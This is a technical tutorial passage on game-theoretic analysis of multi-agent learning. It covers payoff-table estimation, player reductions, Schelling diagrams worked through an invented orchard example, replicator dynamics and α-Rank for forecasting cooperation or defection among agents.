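An estimated table can yield a good equilibrium even when its guarantee is weak. Wellman and colleagues worked out a tiny auction game exactly and then estimated it from 20 samples per profile. The formula gave an ε of about 5.6, so the regret of the estimated equilibrium could have been as high as 11, but it was actually 0.01.

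Bootstrapping estimates the error more realistically. The analyst randomly resamples the collected payoffs with replacement, builds a new table from them, and recalculates the regret of the original equilibrium. The spread of results over many repetitions indicates how uncertain the regret is. In the auction example, 95% of the recalculated regrets were below 0.72.

However, bootstrapping offers no guarantee. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues point out that it can be too optimistic if payoffs are skewed or include outliers, as may well be the case in an orchard that usually survives but occasionally collapses. If no sampled episode includes a collapse, resampling cannot produce one.

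Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that meets the formal requirements with fewer simulations. It samples in rounds, and after each round it stops sampling the entries whose estimates are already accurate enough for finding equilibria. In their experiments, it often needed far less data than sampling every entry equally.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the guarantees for regret to any property that changes at most in proportion to changes in the payoffs. One example is the group's average return, which is off by at most ε if every entry in the table is within ε of its true value. The payoffs don't determine whether an orchard ends up bare, so the analyst has to use the recorded apple counts to estimate that separately.

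All these guarantees apply only to the policies that the simulator runs. If a single network represents cooperators in general, the guarantees don't cover differences between training runs. They would if the simulator used a newly trained network in every episode, but that would usually take far too much compute.

### Leaving some profiles out

A hundred interchangeable agents choosing between two policies have only 101 profiles, although each episode takes longer to simulate with more agents. Adding policies can increase the number of profiles much more. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, note that 20 agents with three policies have 231 profiles, and that a fourth policy would add 1,540. Fifteen agents with fifteen policies have more than 77 million profiles, which would take over two years to simulate at one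 second each.

To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, the analyst needs payoffs only for that profile and the profiles that result when one agent switches policy. For twelve agents with four policies, checking whether universal defection is an equilibrium takes four of the 455 profiles: the one in which everyone defects and the three in which one agent switches to another policy. Checking a mixed equilibrium takes more work, because agents that choose at random could end up in any mixture of the policies they use.

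Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one, but it is also often possible with an incomplete table. One method, minimum-regret-first search, records the largest gain from switching found so far in each profile, then tests another switch from the profile where that gain is smallest. Wellman and colleagues report that it typically finds and confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the possible profiles.

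Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, used an incomplete payoff table to study whether the computers in a network would follow a security protocol if each could choose for itself, a question much like the orchard's. They looked for groups of policies whose mixtures they had already simulated completely, found the candidate equilibria within each group, and then tested whether an agent would gain by switching to a policy outside the group. A profitable switch ruled the candidate out. They confirmed a candidate only after testing every switch in the current set of policies, with more samples than they had used to find it. Compliance at the equilibria was substantial but not universal.

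A candidate equilibrium remains unconfirmed until it has been tested against every policy in the table. An unconfirmed candidate is not yet a prediction, because a player might gain by switching to a policy whose payoff is missing.

### Filling gaps by regression

An analyst can also estimate missing entries by fitting a regression to the ones already in the table, but only if the regression assumes some relation between profiles. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, for example, uses a regression with a separate term for every pair of models, which reproduces the average for each pair and so can't estimate payoffs for a pair that never played.

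Wellman and colleagues added a fourth bidding fraction, 0.4, to the auction game above and estimated its payoffs by assuming they fall midway between the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5. Against two bidders at 0.3, a bidder at 0.3 earns 51.5 and one at 0.5 earns 44.2, so the estimate for 0.4 is 47.85, below the simulated value of 50.48. For a bidder at 0.3 facing one rival at 0.3 and another at 0.4, the same method gave 48.1, above the simulated value of 47.2.

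The first error is only about 5%, but it matters because the forecast depends on the difference between payoffs. Switching from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower a bidder's payoff by about 1, and the interpolated table shows a loss more than three times as large. The switch is still unprofitable, so the equilibrium doesn't change, but an error of the same size in the constructed orchard could reverse the sign of any gap except the one at x = 0.

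Payoffs in games with shared resources may be especially hard to interpolate because they can change abruptly. In Cleanup, losing one cleaner might make little difference, but losing another might let waste rise past the level at which apples stop growing. Linear interpolation would smooth out this drop in payoffs. When Wiedenbeck and Wellman used linear regression on random games with 12 agents and six strategies, the resulting equilibria had about ten times the regret of those from the other methods they tested.

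More flexible models can do better. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, trained neural networks to predict what an agent would earn from each policy if every other agent chose its policy at random with given probabilities. Their method needs data on only a tiny fraction of a game's outcomes. With any model, it is worth setting aside some simulated profiles to check its predictions, particularly near the point where C(x) and D(x) cross.

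### Reducing the number of players

The last method replaces a many-agent game with one that has fewer players. Each simulation still includes the full number of agents, but the analyst runs only some of the possible mixtures.

An older version, hierarchical reduction, treats each player in the small game as a block of agents that always act together. If five players represent 25 agents, one player switching policy means five agents switch at once. In a game like Cleanup, five agents who start cleaning together might bring the apples back, while one agent cleaning alone might achieve nothing. The reduced table would then show a gain from switching that no individual agent could obtain.

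Wiedenbeck and Wellman designed deviation-preserving reduction to avoid this. Each player in the small game represents a single agent when the analyst calculates its own payoff, and its co-players represent everyone else. Suppose the full game has N agents and the reduced game n players. Each co-player then stands for q = (N − 1)/(n − 1) agents, and the payoff to policy s is

u_reduced(s; c₁, c₂, …) = u_full(s; qc₁, qc₂, …),

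where c₁, c₂ and so on are the numbers of co-players using each policy. (If q is not a whole number, the analyst has to round the counts.) With cooperators and defectors only, this amounts to C_reduced(x) = C(qx) and D_reduced(x) = D(qx).

When 25 agents are reduced to five players, q is 6, so the entry for a cooperator with two cooperating co-players comes from a simulation in which a cooperator has 12 cooperating and 12 defecting co-players. If everyone uses the same policy, the reduced table has the same payoffs as the full table for keeping that policy and for being the only one to switch. Such a profile is therefore an equilibrium of one table if and only if it is an equilibrium of the other. The reduction is only approximate for equilibria that mix policies.

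For a reduced game with n players and strategy set S, the number of full-size profiles to simulate is |S| × (n + |S| − 2 choose n − 1). *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) applies the method to a market with 25 traders and ten strategies. Reducing the game to five players leaves 7,150 profiles to simulate, compared with about 52 million in the full game.

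Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the method on games small enough to check the answers, including random games of several kinds and a simulated credit network. For any number of simulated profiles, the method produced equilibria with lower regret than hierarchical reduction did, and nearly all the differences were statistically significant.

Brinkman (2018), in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, used it on much larger games, with up to 216 traders reduced to six players, so that each co-player stood for up to 43 traders. Brinkman ran every profile 10,000 times, then checked the equilibria in the full market by simulating traders who switched strategy. For the markets with 216 traders, the 95% upper limits on regret were between about 7 and 44, which is small compared with the standard deviation of the traders' private valuations of the asset,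 about 2,200. In markets with six traders, which needed no reduction, the limits were about 3 and 8. Sampling error accounts for some of the regret in both cases.

These results are encouraging, but a market with 216 traders is a favourable case because no single trader has much influence. Deviation-preserving reduction relies on payoffs changing smoothly between the simulated mixtures. For an orchard with 25 agents, a reduction to five players covers only 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 cooperating co-players. If the trees start to die off when there are fewer than 15 cooperators, the table will show that something changed between 12 and 18 but not where. If C(x) and D(x) cross twice in that interval, it will show neither crossing. With only two policies, the analyst can usually avoid this risk by simulating all 26 profiles, since the reduction already uses ten of them.

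## Drawing and reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram plots the curves C(x) and D(x), with x, the number of cooperating co-players, on the horizontal axis. Schelling devised the diagram for people's choices, such as whether to get vaccinated, keep a dog on a leash or carry a tow cable in the car. His 1973 paper covers most of what an analyst can read from the diagram today.

### Schelling's model

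The people in Schelling's model are interchangeable, so only the number making each choice matters, not who they are or the order in which they decide. Agents in an orchard rarely fit this exactly, but they come close if the analyst has shuffled their starting positions.

He called the effect of a choice on the chooser's own payoff the internality, and its effect on everyone else's the externality. In a prisoner's dilemma the two have opposite signs and the externality is larger. Extending this idea to larger groups, Schelling defined a multi-person prisoner's dilemma by four conditions:

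- Everyone has the same two choices and the same payoffs.
- The same choice is dominant for everyone.
- Whichever choice a person makes, they do better the more of the others make the dominated choice.
- There is a number k, greater than 1, such that k or more people who make the dominated choice are better off than if everyone had made the dominant one. Fewer than k are not.

In the orchard, the dominated choice would be to cooperate, so k is the size of the smallest coalition whose members earn more than they would if nobody cooperated, even when everyone else free rides. Each member could earn still more by leaving, and the free riders earn more than the members do. Du and colleagues call k the minimum viable coalition size and note that a dilemma with a larger k generally takes more coordination to resolve.

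How k changes with the size of the group depends on the problem. Schelling's examples are a lighthouse and a whaling ground. If the light is worth the same to each shipowner however many use it, the number of owners needed to share its cost stays the same as more free riders arrive. But whether whalers gain by limiting their catch depends on how many other ships hunt without limit. If there are enough of those ships, the whalers who limit their catch can't gain, however many of them there are. An orchard is probably more like the whaling ground, so a k measured with five agents is a poor guide to k for fifty.

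### Reading the constructed orchard

These are the invented payoffs for the five-agent orchard again, with the difference between the two policies added.

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return, C(x) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Defector's return, D(x) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Gain from cooperating, C(x) − D(x) | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

To draw the diagram, the analyst plots the ten returns as points, adds an error bar to each, and joins the points for each policy. The lines are only a visual aid, since the number of cooperating co-players is always a whole number. Both curves rise from left to right. The defector's curve starts higher, and the cooperator's curve overtakes it between x = 2 and x = 3.

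The ends of the curves are the best place to start. If everyone cooperates, each agent has four cooperating co-players and earns C(4) = 14, at the right end of the cooperator's curve. If everyone defects, each earns D(0) = 5, at the left end of the defector's curve. Each agent therefore earns 9 more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

The higher curve at each x shows which action pays more. Here, defecting pays more when zero, one or two co-players cooperate, and cooperating pays more when three or four do, so there is fear but no greed, as in a stag hunt.

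The same comparisons identify the equilibria. A profile with c cooperators is an equilibrium if

C(c − 1) ≥ D(c − 1) and D(c) ≥ C(c).

The left-hand condition means that no cooperator, with its c − 1 cooperating co-players, would gain by defecting. The right-hand condition means that no defector would gain by cooperating. If everyone defects, only the condition on defectors applies, and it holds because 5 is more than 2. If everyone cooperates, only the condition on cooperators applies, and it holds because 14 is more than 12. The four mixed profiles all fail:

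| Number of cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group average | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5.2 | The cooperator |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | Either cooperator |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 8.2 | Any of the five |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 11.2 | The defector |
| 5 | 14 | – | 14 | Nobody |

With three cooperators, a cooperator could raise its return from 7 to 8 by defecting, and a defector could raise its return from 10 to 11 by cooperating. This profile is the dividing point between the two equilibria, because a player can gain by moving toward either one.

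The value of k is one more than the smallest x at which C(x) is above D(0), because the agent itself also counts as a cooperator. Here D(0) is 5, C(1) is 4 and C(2) is 7, so k is 3. Three agents that committed to cooperating would each earn 7 instead of 5. In this orchard, they would also give the other two a reason to cooperate, because an agent with three cooperating co-players earns more by joining them. These two thresholds can differ. Schelling drew a case in which a coalition is large enough to benefit its members but too small to make anyone else want to join.

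The group average rises with each additional cooperator, from 5 to 14. It is easier to plot against the total number of cooperators than against x, because it depends on every agent's choice. With three cooperating co-players, the average is 11.2 if the remaining agent cooperates and 8.2 if it defects. Hughes and colleagues do plot the average against x, as a dotted line, and specify that it assumes the remaining agent defects.

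### Where the curves cross

A single crossing can mean two different things, depending on which curve is higher on the left. In the constructed orchard, the defector's curve is higher there, so each choice becomes more attractive as it becomes more common, and there is an equilibrium at each end. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found this shape in their rowing game. When three of the other five players were paddlers, a player earned about 800 as a paddler and 490 as a flailer, but flailers earned more when paddlers were rare.

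If the curves don't cross, one policy is dominant. If that policy is defection, universal defection is the only equilibrium. Schelling pointed out that this case may differ from the previous one only in population size. Suppose two agents left the constructed orchard and the curves stayed the same. Each of the remaining three could have at most two cooperating co-players, so defecting would always give a higher payoff. The stag hunt would have become a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation would still be better than mutual defection (7 against 5) but would no longer be an equilibrium.

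In a real orchard, the curves would probably change, since two fewer agents would be eating the apples. But the example shows that a smaller simulation may leave out the part of the diagram where the curves cross, so the analyst should simulate the full number of agents.

When the cooperator's curve is higher on the left and lower on the right, each choice becomes less attractive the more common it is. Cleanup might have this shape, because somebody has to clean the river before anyone can eat. The following payoffs are also invented:

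| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return, C(x) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Defector's return, D(x) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

An agent gets a higher payoff by cooperating when at most one co-player cooperates, and by defecting otherwise. In every equilibrium without random choices, two agents cooperate and get 6 each, while three defect and get 9 each. All five would be better off if everyone cooperated and got 10, but then any one of them could get 15 by defecting. This is the many-player version of chicken, with greed but no fear. The diagram doesn't show which agents will clean and which will free-ride.

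*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) includes diagrams of both shapes. In its stag hunt, an agent does better by hunting the stag if at least one co-player also hunts it. In its snowdrift game, an agent should clear the snow if nobody else will, and otherwise leave the work to others.

The group average may be highest somewhere other than at the equilibrium or full cooperation. In the invented Cleanup table, it is 10.2 with four cooperators and one defector, 10 when everyone cooperates, and 7.8 at the equilibrium. Schelling's real-world example is vaccination, where the last few people vaccinated may run a small risk of side effects while adding almost nothing to everyone else's protection. Reaching the best mixture is harder than getting everyone to cooperate, because the group also has to decide who may defect. Schelling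 suggested taking turns, drawing lots or compensating the cooperators.

An equilibrium can look better in a small group than it would in a large one. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, studied four learning controllers that drew water from a shared treatment plant. For some of the learning algorithms, the equilibrium was also the profile with the highest average return. A referee (NeurIPS reviews, 2020) suspected that this was partly because there were so few agents. Stretching the same curves over a larger group would add possible mixtures near the crossing, and the equilibrium would shift towards fewer cooperators while the best mixture stayed where it was. The referee conceded that the curves would be unlikely to keep their shape in a larger group.

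Curves can also cross more than once, as in Schelling's example of spraying crops against insects. A farmer who sprays alone wastes the effort, because insects come back from the neighbours' fields. Spraying becomes worthwhile if some neighbours also spray, but if nearly all of them do, too few insects are left to justify the expense. In one equilibrium, nobody sprays. In another, most farmers spray and a few rely on them. Pretorius and colleagues found two crossings for controllers that learned independently, with equilibria at two and four cooperators out of four.

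### Who benefits from another cooperator

The gap between the curves determines what an agent should do, and the slopes show how its choice affects the others. When one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, any other agent that had x cooperating co-players gains C(x + 1) − C(x) if it cooperates and D(x + 1) − D(x) if it defects. If both curves rise throughout, as in the constructed orchard, an extra cooperator helps everyone else. Schelling calls this a uniform externality, and it is negative if both curves fall instead.

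The slopes also explain why the group can gain when an agent loses by switching to cooperation. If one co-player already cooperates, the switching agent's return falls by 2, from 6 to 4. The other four agents, one cooperator and three defectors, each gain 2. The group therefore gains 8 − 2 = 6, which raises its average from 5.2 to 6.4.

If one curve rises and the other falls, the externality is contingent, meaning that a switch helps agents making one choice and hurts agents making the other. In Schelling's version of the commons, each herder who moves cattle from one of two pastures to the other relieves crowding in the old pasture and adds to it in the new one. Drivers choosing between two roads affect each other in the same way.

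He used the roads to show that reaching an equilibrium can make matters worse. Drivers who know nothing about either road may split about evenly between them, which can be better overall than the equilibrium. If a traffic helicopter then reports which road is less crowded, drivers will move to it until both roads are equally bad.

The names "cooperator" and "defector" don't fit when there is a contingent externality, because neither choice is good for everyone else. "Cooperator" was therefore a doubtful name for the non-firing agents that Perolat and colleagues studied after 3,000 episodes of training. A forecast of more "cooperation" among such agents would not necessarily mean higher returns for all the others.

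### When is it a social dilemma?

Hughes and colleagues extended the two-player conditions for a social dilemma to N players. In terms of C(x) and D(x), their conditions are:

- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that mutual cooperation is better than being the only cooperator;
- D(0) > C(0), which is fear, or D(N − 1) > C(N − 1), which is greed, or both.

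The original wording requires defection to have a higher payoff than cooperation for "sufficiently small" or "sufficiently large" numbers of cooperators. Since x only runs from 0 to N − 1, it is enough to check x = 0 and x = N − 1. The constructed orchard qualifies because 14 > 5, 14 > 2 and 5 > 2.

With two players, C(1), D(0), C(0) and D(1) are R, P, S and T, so these conditions match the earlier ones, except that none corresponds to 2R > T + S. A game can therefore count as an N-player dilemma even if the group would earn the most when some members defect, as in the invented Cleanup table.

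Two players who face both fear and greed are in a prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant. In a larger group, defection may not be dominant even when both are present, because fear and greed describe only the ends of the diagram. Farmers deciding whether to spray face both, yet spraying is the better choice when a moderate number of the others spray. A forecaster who checked only for fear and greed would miss the equilibrium in which most farmers spray.

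The second of these conditions has a flaw in its published form. Hughes and colleagues write it as R_c(N) > R_c(0), where R_c(ℓ) is the average payoff of the cooperating policies when ℓ of the N players cooperate. R_c(0) is then undefined, because a group with no cooperators has no average cooperator payoff. They evidently mean the payoff of a lone cooperator, which is R_c(1) in their notation and C(0) here. If ℓ counted only a player's cooperating co-players, R_c(0) would be defined, but R_c(N) would not, because no player has N co-players.

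Pretorius and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues (in October 2026) all reprinted the term. Code that follows the printed condition literally will look up an entry that doesn't exist. If the software uses zero for the missing entry, the condition will hold whenever mutual cooperation has a positive payoff. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem in the appendix of their OpenSocialJax paper by defining C(x) as R_c(x + 1) and D(x) as R_d(x).

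### The wrong horizontal axis

Miscounting by one can also spoil the diagram itself. Suppose an analyst plots both curves against the total number of cooperators in the group and compares the points above each number. In the constructed orchard, these would be the returns in the table of six profiles:

| Total number of cooperators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
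| Defector's return | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The defector's return is higher every time, so defection appears dominant. The analyst would forecast universal defection and miss the equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and earns 14.

All eight returns are correct, but the argument compares two different agents in the same group. It should compare what one agent would earn from each choice. In a group with four cooperators and one defector, the defector has four cooperating co-players and each cooperator has three. The defector would earn 12 and each cooperator 11, but the defector would earn 14 if it switched, because it would then be the fifth cooperator.

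When an extra cooperator benefits defectors, this mistake always makes defection look better than it is. It compares a cooperator who has x cooperating co-players with a defector who has x + 1, which inflates the advantage of defecting by D(x + 1) − D(x). In the example, this difference is 1 at x = 0 and 2 from x = 1 to x = 3, which is enough to hide the crossing. The mistake also leaves out the comparison at x = 4, the most favourable one for cooperation, because a group of five cooperators has no defector to compare them with.

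Schelling drew his curves against the number of others who make a given choice. He was mostly thinking of large populations, where counting one person more or less hardly matters, but it does matter in a group of five, where one agent is a quarter of the axis.

Payoffs can also be plotted against the total number of cooperators, as long as the analyst compares the right points. Pretorius and colleagues plotted theirs this way and correctly tested for an incentive to defect by comparing R_d(n − 1) with R_c(n), which lie diagonally from each other on their diagrams. The NeurIPS referee accepted that either axis is valid in principle but recommended counting only the other cooperators. The points to compare then lie directly above one another, which lets readers see dominance and equilibria immediately. Pretorius and colleagues kept the total in the main text and added diagrams with the other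 axis in a supplement.

The referee also objected that they circle payoffs and call them equilibria, since an equilibrium is a strategy profile. When the x-axis counts cooperating co-players, a profile with c cooperators and at least one defector corresponds to two points, C(c − 1) for the cooperators at x = c − 1 and D(c) for the defectors at x = c.

Other researchers are less careful about which points they compare. Hughes and colleagues drew their diagrams correctly, plotting R_c(ℓ + 1) against R_d(ℓ), but their printed tests for fear and greed compare R_d(i) with R_c(i). If i is the total number of cooperators, as their definition implies, the greed test would be positive for the constructed orchard, because 12 is more than 11.

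Perolat and colleagues concluded that firing the beam was dominant because, for any number of non-firing agents, those that fired earned more than those that didn't. They describe the horizontal axis as the number of other non-firing agents in one place and as the total number of non-firing agents in another. If the axis shows the total, they compared the wrong points, though their conclusion could still be right if the gap between the curves was wide enough.

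Confusion about the diagram predates its use in machine learning. In *The Schelling Diagram*, Carling (1987) argued that Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* was ambiguous between two kinds of diagram that look alike but mean different things.

### What the curves leave out

Even a correctly drawn diagram covers only two policies, and a third can change the outcome even if no agent ends up using it. One of Schelling's examples also applies to the orchard. Suppose a policy of mild restraint helps the other agents as much as full cooperation does, and let x be the number of co-players using either policy. Suppose also that an agent using mild restraint earns 5.5, 7, 8.5, 10.5 and 12.5 as x goes from 0 to 4.

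With these payoffs, an agent surrounded by defectors does best to adopt mild restraint, which yields 5.5, while defection yields 5. Mild restraint remains the best choice until three co-players are restrained, when full cooperation becomes better. Universal defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only remaining equilibrium is universal full cooperation. No agent uses mild restraint at that equilibrium, but an analyst who left it out of the table would wrongly conclude that the agents sharing the orchard could get stuck at universal defection.

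The order in which agents choose can matter just as much. If the five agents in the original two-policy orchard choose at the same time, the diagram leaves two possible outcomes. Now suppose they choose one after another, can see all the earlier choices and can't change their own. If the first four cooperate, the fifth will too, because 14 is more than 12. The fourth agent can foresee this, so it will cooperate if the first three have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so all five can expect to get 14, the highest return in the table, by cooperating. Both cases have the same payoffs and therefore the same diagram.

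Each point on a curve is also an average, which may hide a wide spread. C(2) = 7 could mean that a cooperator earns about 7 in every episode, or that it earns 14 when the orchard survives and nothing when it collapses. An agent that maximises its expected return has the same incentive in both cases, but a developer worried about depletion would want to know which case applies. The average may also combine cooperators in very different positions, such as cleaners and pickers in Cleanup. If the agents' types are known, the analyst can draw separate curves for each type, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) does for agents that get larger and smaller rewards.

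Finally, the diagram doesn't show whether or how learning agents would reach an equilibrium. Schelling thought the equilibria in his diagrams should be called "potential" because he had left out timing, information, bargaining, custom and imitation. Learning adds another difficulty, because an agent on the diagram switches from defecting to cooperating in a single step, while a neural network usually changes its behaviour gradually. An agent that has learned to leave a few apples, but not yet which ones, might earn less than it would under either policy in the table. It could then go back to taking everything, even where the cooperator's curve is higher.

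## Turning payoffs into a forecast

To predict an outcome from a payoff table, the analyst must also assume something about how agents choose or change their policies. Two forecasters can use the same table and starting point for the constructed orchard and still disagree completely.

Suppose each of five agents first tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting. One forecaster assumes that the agents then reconsider one at a time, in random order, and switch whenever that would raise their payoff. If four or five agents start as cooperators (a chance of 6 in 32), everyone ends up cooperating. If three do (10 in 32), any of the five would gain by switching, so everyone ends up cooperating only if one of the two defectors reconsiders first. If fewer than three do, everyone ends up defecting. The chance of universal cooperation is therefore 6/32 + 2/5 × 10/32, or about 31%. The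 other forecaster assumes that a policy gradually becomes more or less common depending on its average payoff, which makes the chance zero, as calculated below.

### Nash equilibrium and regret

The simplest assumption is that agents settle at a Nash equilibrium. The Schelling diagram showed that the orchard has two, universal defection and universal cooperation. Every other profile's distance from equilibrium can be measured by its regret, the most any agent could gain by switching alone. With c cooperators, regret is the largest of zero, a cooperator's gain from defecting, D(c − 1) − C(c − 1), and a defector's gain from cooperating, C(c) − D(c).

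| Number of cooperators | Cooperator's gain from switching | Defector's gain from switching | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | – | 0 |

Regret does not measure how likely a profile is. The profile with three cooperators has the lowest regret of the four mixed profiles, but agents are unlikely to stay in it because all five would gain by deviating.

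Besides universal cooperation and universal defection, the orchard has an equilibrium in which every agent chooses at random, cooperating about 62% of the time. Game theorists call the problem of choosing among equilibria equilibrium selection. The payoff dominance criterion favours universal cooperation because it gives everyone 14 instead of 5. The risk dominance criterion favours the choice that does better when an agent has no idea what the others will do, which in a two-player game like the stag hunt means treating the co-player as equally likely to make either choice. The same test in the orchard favours defection, because against four co-players who toss coins a defector earns about 8.1 on average and a cooperator about 7.4.

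Neither criterion follows from the definition of an equilibrium, so a forecaster who uses one makes a further assumption about the agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium as a known result for noisy agents that learn independently. This is a reason to expect defection here, but that prediction depends on how the agents learn.

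### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics is a rule for how the mixture of policies changes over time. It comes from evolutionary biology, where types that reproduce faster than average become more common. If sᵢ is the share of agents using policy i, fᵢ is that policy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of all agents, then

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

With only two policies, one number p, the share of cooperators, describes the whole mixture, and the equation becomes

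dp/dt = p(1 − p)G(p),

where G(p) is the average gain from cooperating instead of defecting. To calculate it for the orchard, suppose each of an agent's four co-players cooperates with probability p. The chance that exactly x of them cooperate follows the binomial distribution, so

G(p) = Σ (4 choose x) pˣ(1 − p)⁴⁻ˣ [C(x) − D(x)],

with x running from 0 to 4. At p = 0.5, the terms are:

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
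|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of x | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| C(x) − D(x) | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Product | −0.19 | −0.50 | −0.38 | +0.25 | +0.13 |

They add up to about −0.69, so cooperation becomes rarer. G(p) rises with p, so it falls further as cooperation declines, and the population moves toward universal defection. This is why the second forecaster gave cooperation no chance. G(p) reaches zero near p = 0.62, the same mixture as in the random equilibrium above. A population ends in universal defection if it starts below that share and in universal cooperation if it starts above it.

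An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Universal cooperation would have a 38% chance if all starting shares were equally likely, but an analyst rarely has grounds for assuming they are. Wellman and colleagues describe running the equation in small steps from several starting mixtures and checking the regret of the mixture where each run stops. One reason for using several starting mixtures is that a single run finds at most one equilibrium.

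A related idea is evolutionary stability. A policy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of agents using another policy can't spread among agents that use it. In a two-player game, the established policy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, the established policy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. By similar reasoning, both uniform populations in the orchard are stable, because a rare cooperator among defectors loses about 3 and a rare defector among cooperators loses about 2. The 62% mixture is not stable, because a few extra cooperators make cooperation the better choice for everyone. Evolutionary stability therefore rules out one of the three equilibria but gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

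In the invented Cleanup table, the gain from cooperating starts positive and turns negative as more co-players clean. G(p) is zero at about p = 0.35, and the population moves towards that share from any starting mix. What this predicts for a group of five depends on whether the agents share a network. A single p suits five copies of one network, with each copy's policy chosen at random before each episode. Such a group would have no cleaners in about 11% of episodes. Five agents that learn separately each need their own p, and the mixture in which all five have the same p is then unstable. If one agent cleans slightly more than the rest, cleaning becomes less worthwhile for the others, so they clean less, which makes cleaning more worthwhile for the first. The forecast for separate learners is therefore two cleaners and three pickers.

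With three or more policies, the dynamics may never settle. When Garrido-Merchán simulated rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three policies moved in a closed loop while the average return stayed at zero. A developer watching only the returns would think training had converged.

### α-Rank

If the forecast can't depend on a starting point, because nobody knows it, an analyst can ask where agents would spend most of their time in the very long run. α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, answers this with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state is a profile. The chain works as follows:

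1. Give each agent's seat in the game its own population of m individuals, all using the same policy.
2. Introduce one mutant with a different policy into one of the populations. Mutations are so rare that the mutant's policy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears.
3. Compare pairs of individuals within that population. An individual that earns f copies one that earns f′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(α(f − f′))).
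4. Calculate the chance that the mutant's policy takes over. If it earns Δ more than the established policy, the chance is (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if the two earn the same.
5. Use these chances as the probabilities of moving from one profile to the next, and find the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time in each profile.

The parameter α is the selection intensity. Payoffs make no difference at α = 0, and at high α a policy that earns less almost never takes over. As long as α is finite, even a losing mutant has some chance of taking over, so the chain can get from any profile to any other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, whatever its starting point. The profiles can be ranked by the share of time the chain spends in each, whereas the Nash test gives the same result for universal cooperation and universal defection.

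With two policies and interchangeable agents, the chain spends e^((m − 1)αΣ) times as long in universal cooperation as in universal defection, where Σ is the sum of C(x) − D(x) over all x. For the orchard, Σ = −3 − 2 − 1 + 1 + 2 = −3, so universal defection ranks above universal cooperation at any positive α. Omidshafiei and colleagues use m = 50 and α = 0.1 in their small examples. With those values, the orchard's agents would spend more than 99.999% of the time in universal defection. With α lowered to 0.01, they would spend 24% of the time there, 5% in universal cooperation, and the rest in mixed profiles. Because the result can depend so much on α, Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

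Even a unique distribution can be split between outcomes. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The chain spends half its time in each of the game's two equilibria.

The more serious problem is that "the long run" may be much longer than any training run. In the orchard with m = 50 and α = 0.1, a group that starts in universal cooperation would go through about ten million mutations, on average, before it fell to two cooperators and then moved to defection. So although α-Rank puts defection first, agents that start out cooperating might well keep cooperating for as long as anyone observes them. The ranking is better suited to a large pool of agents that developers keep replacing than to five agents in one training run.

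### From evolution to learning

Agents in training don't reproduce, so it isn't obvious why an equation from biology should describe them. One reason is that some simple learning rules behave the same way on average. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and adjusts p after every episode, using payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it cooperated and earned u, it raises p by hu(1 − p), where h is a small step size. If it defected and earned u, it lowers p by hup. Since it cooperates a fraction p of the time, the average change is

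p × hf_C(1 − p) − (1 − p) × hf_D p = hp(1 − p)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting. This is the replicator equation multiplied by h. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that, as h shrinks towards zero, the learning process follows the equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time (with time rescaled to match the smaller steps). The result doesn't cover large steps or unlimited training, where chance can carry the agents elsewhere. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several other learning schemes that lead to the same equation.

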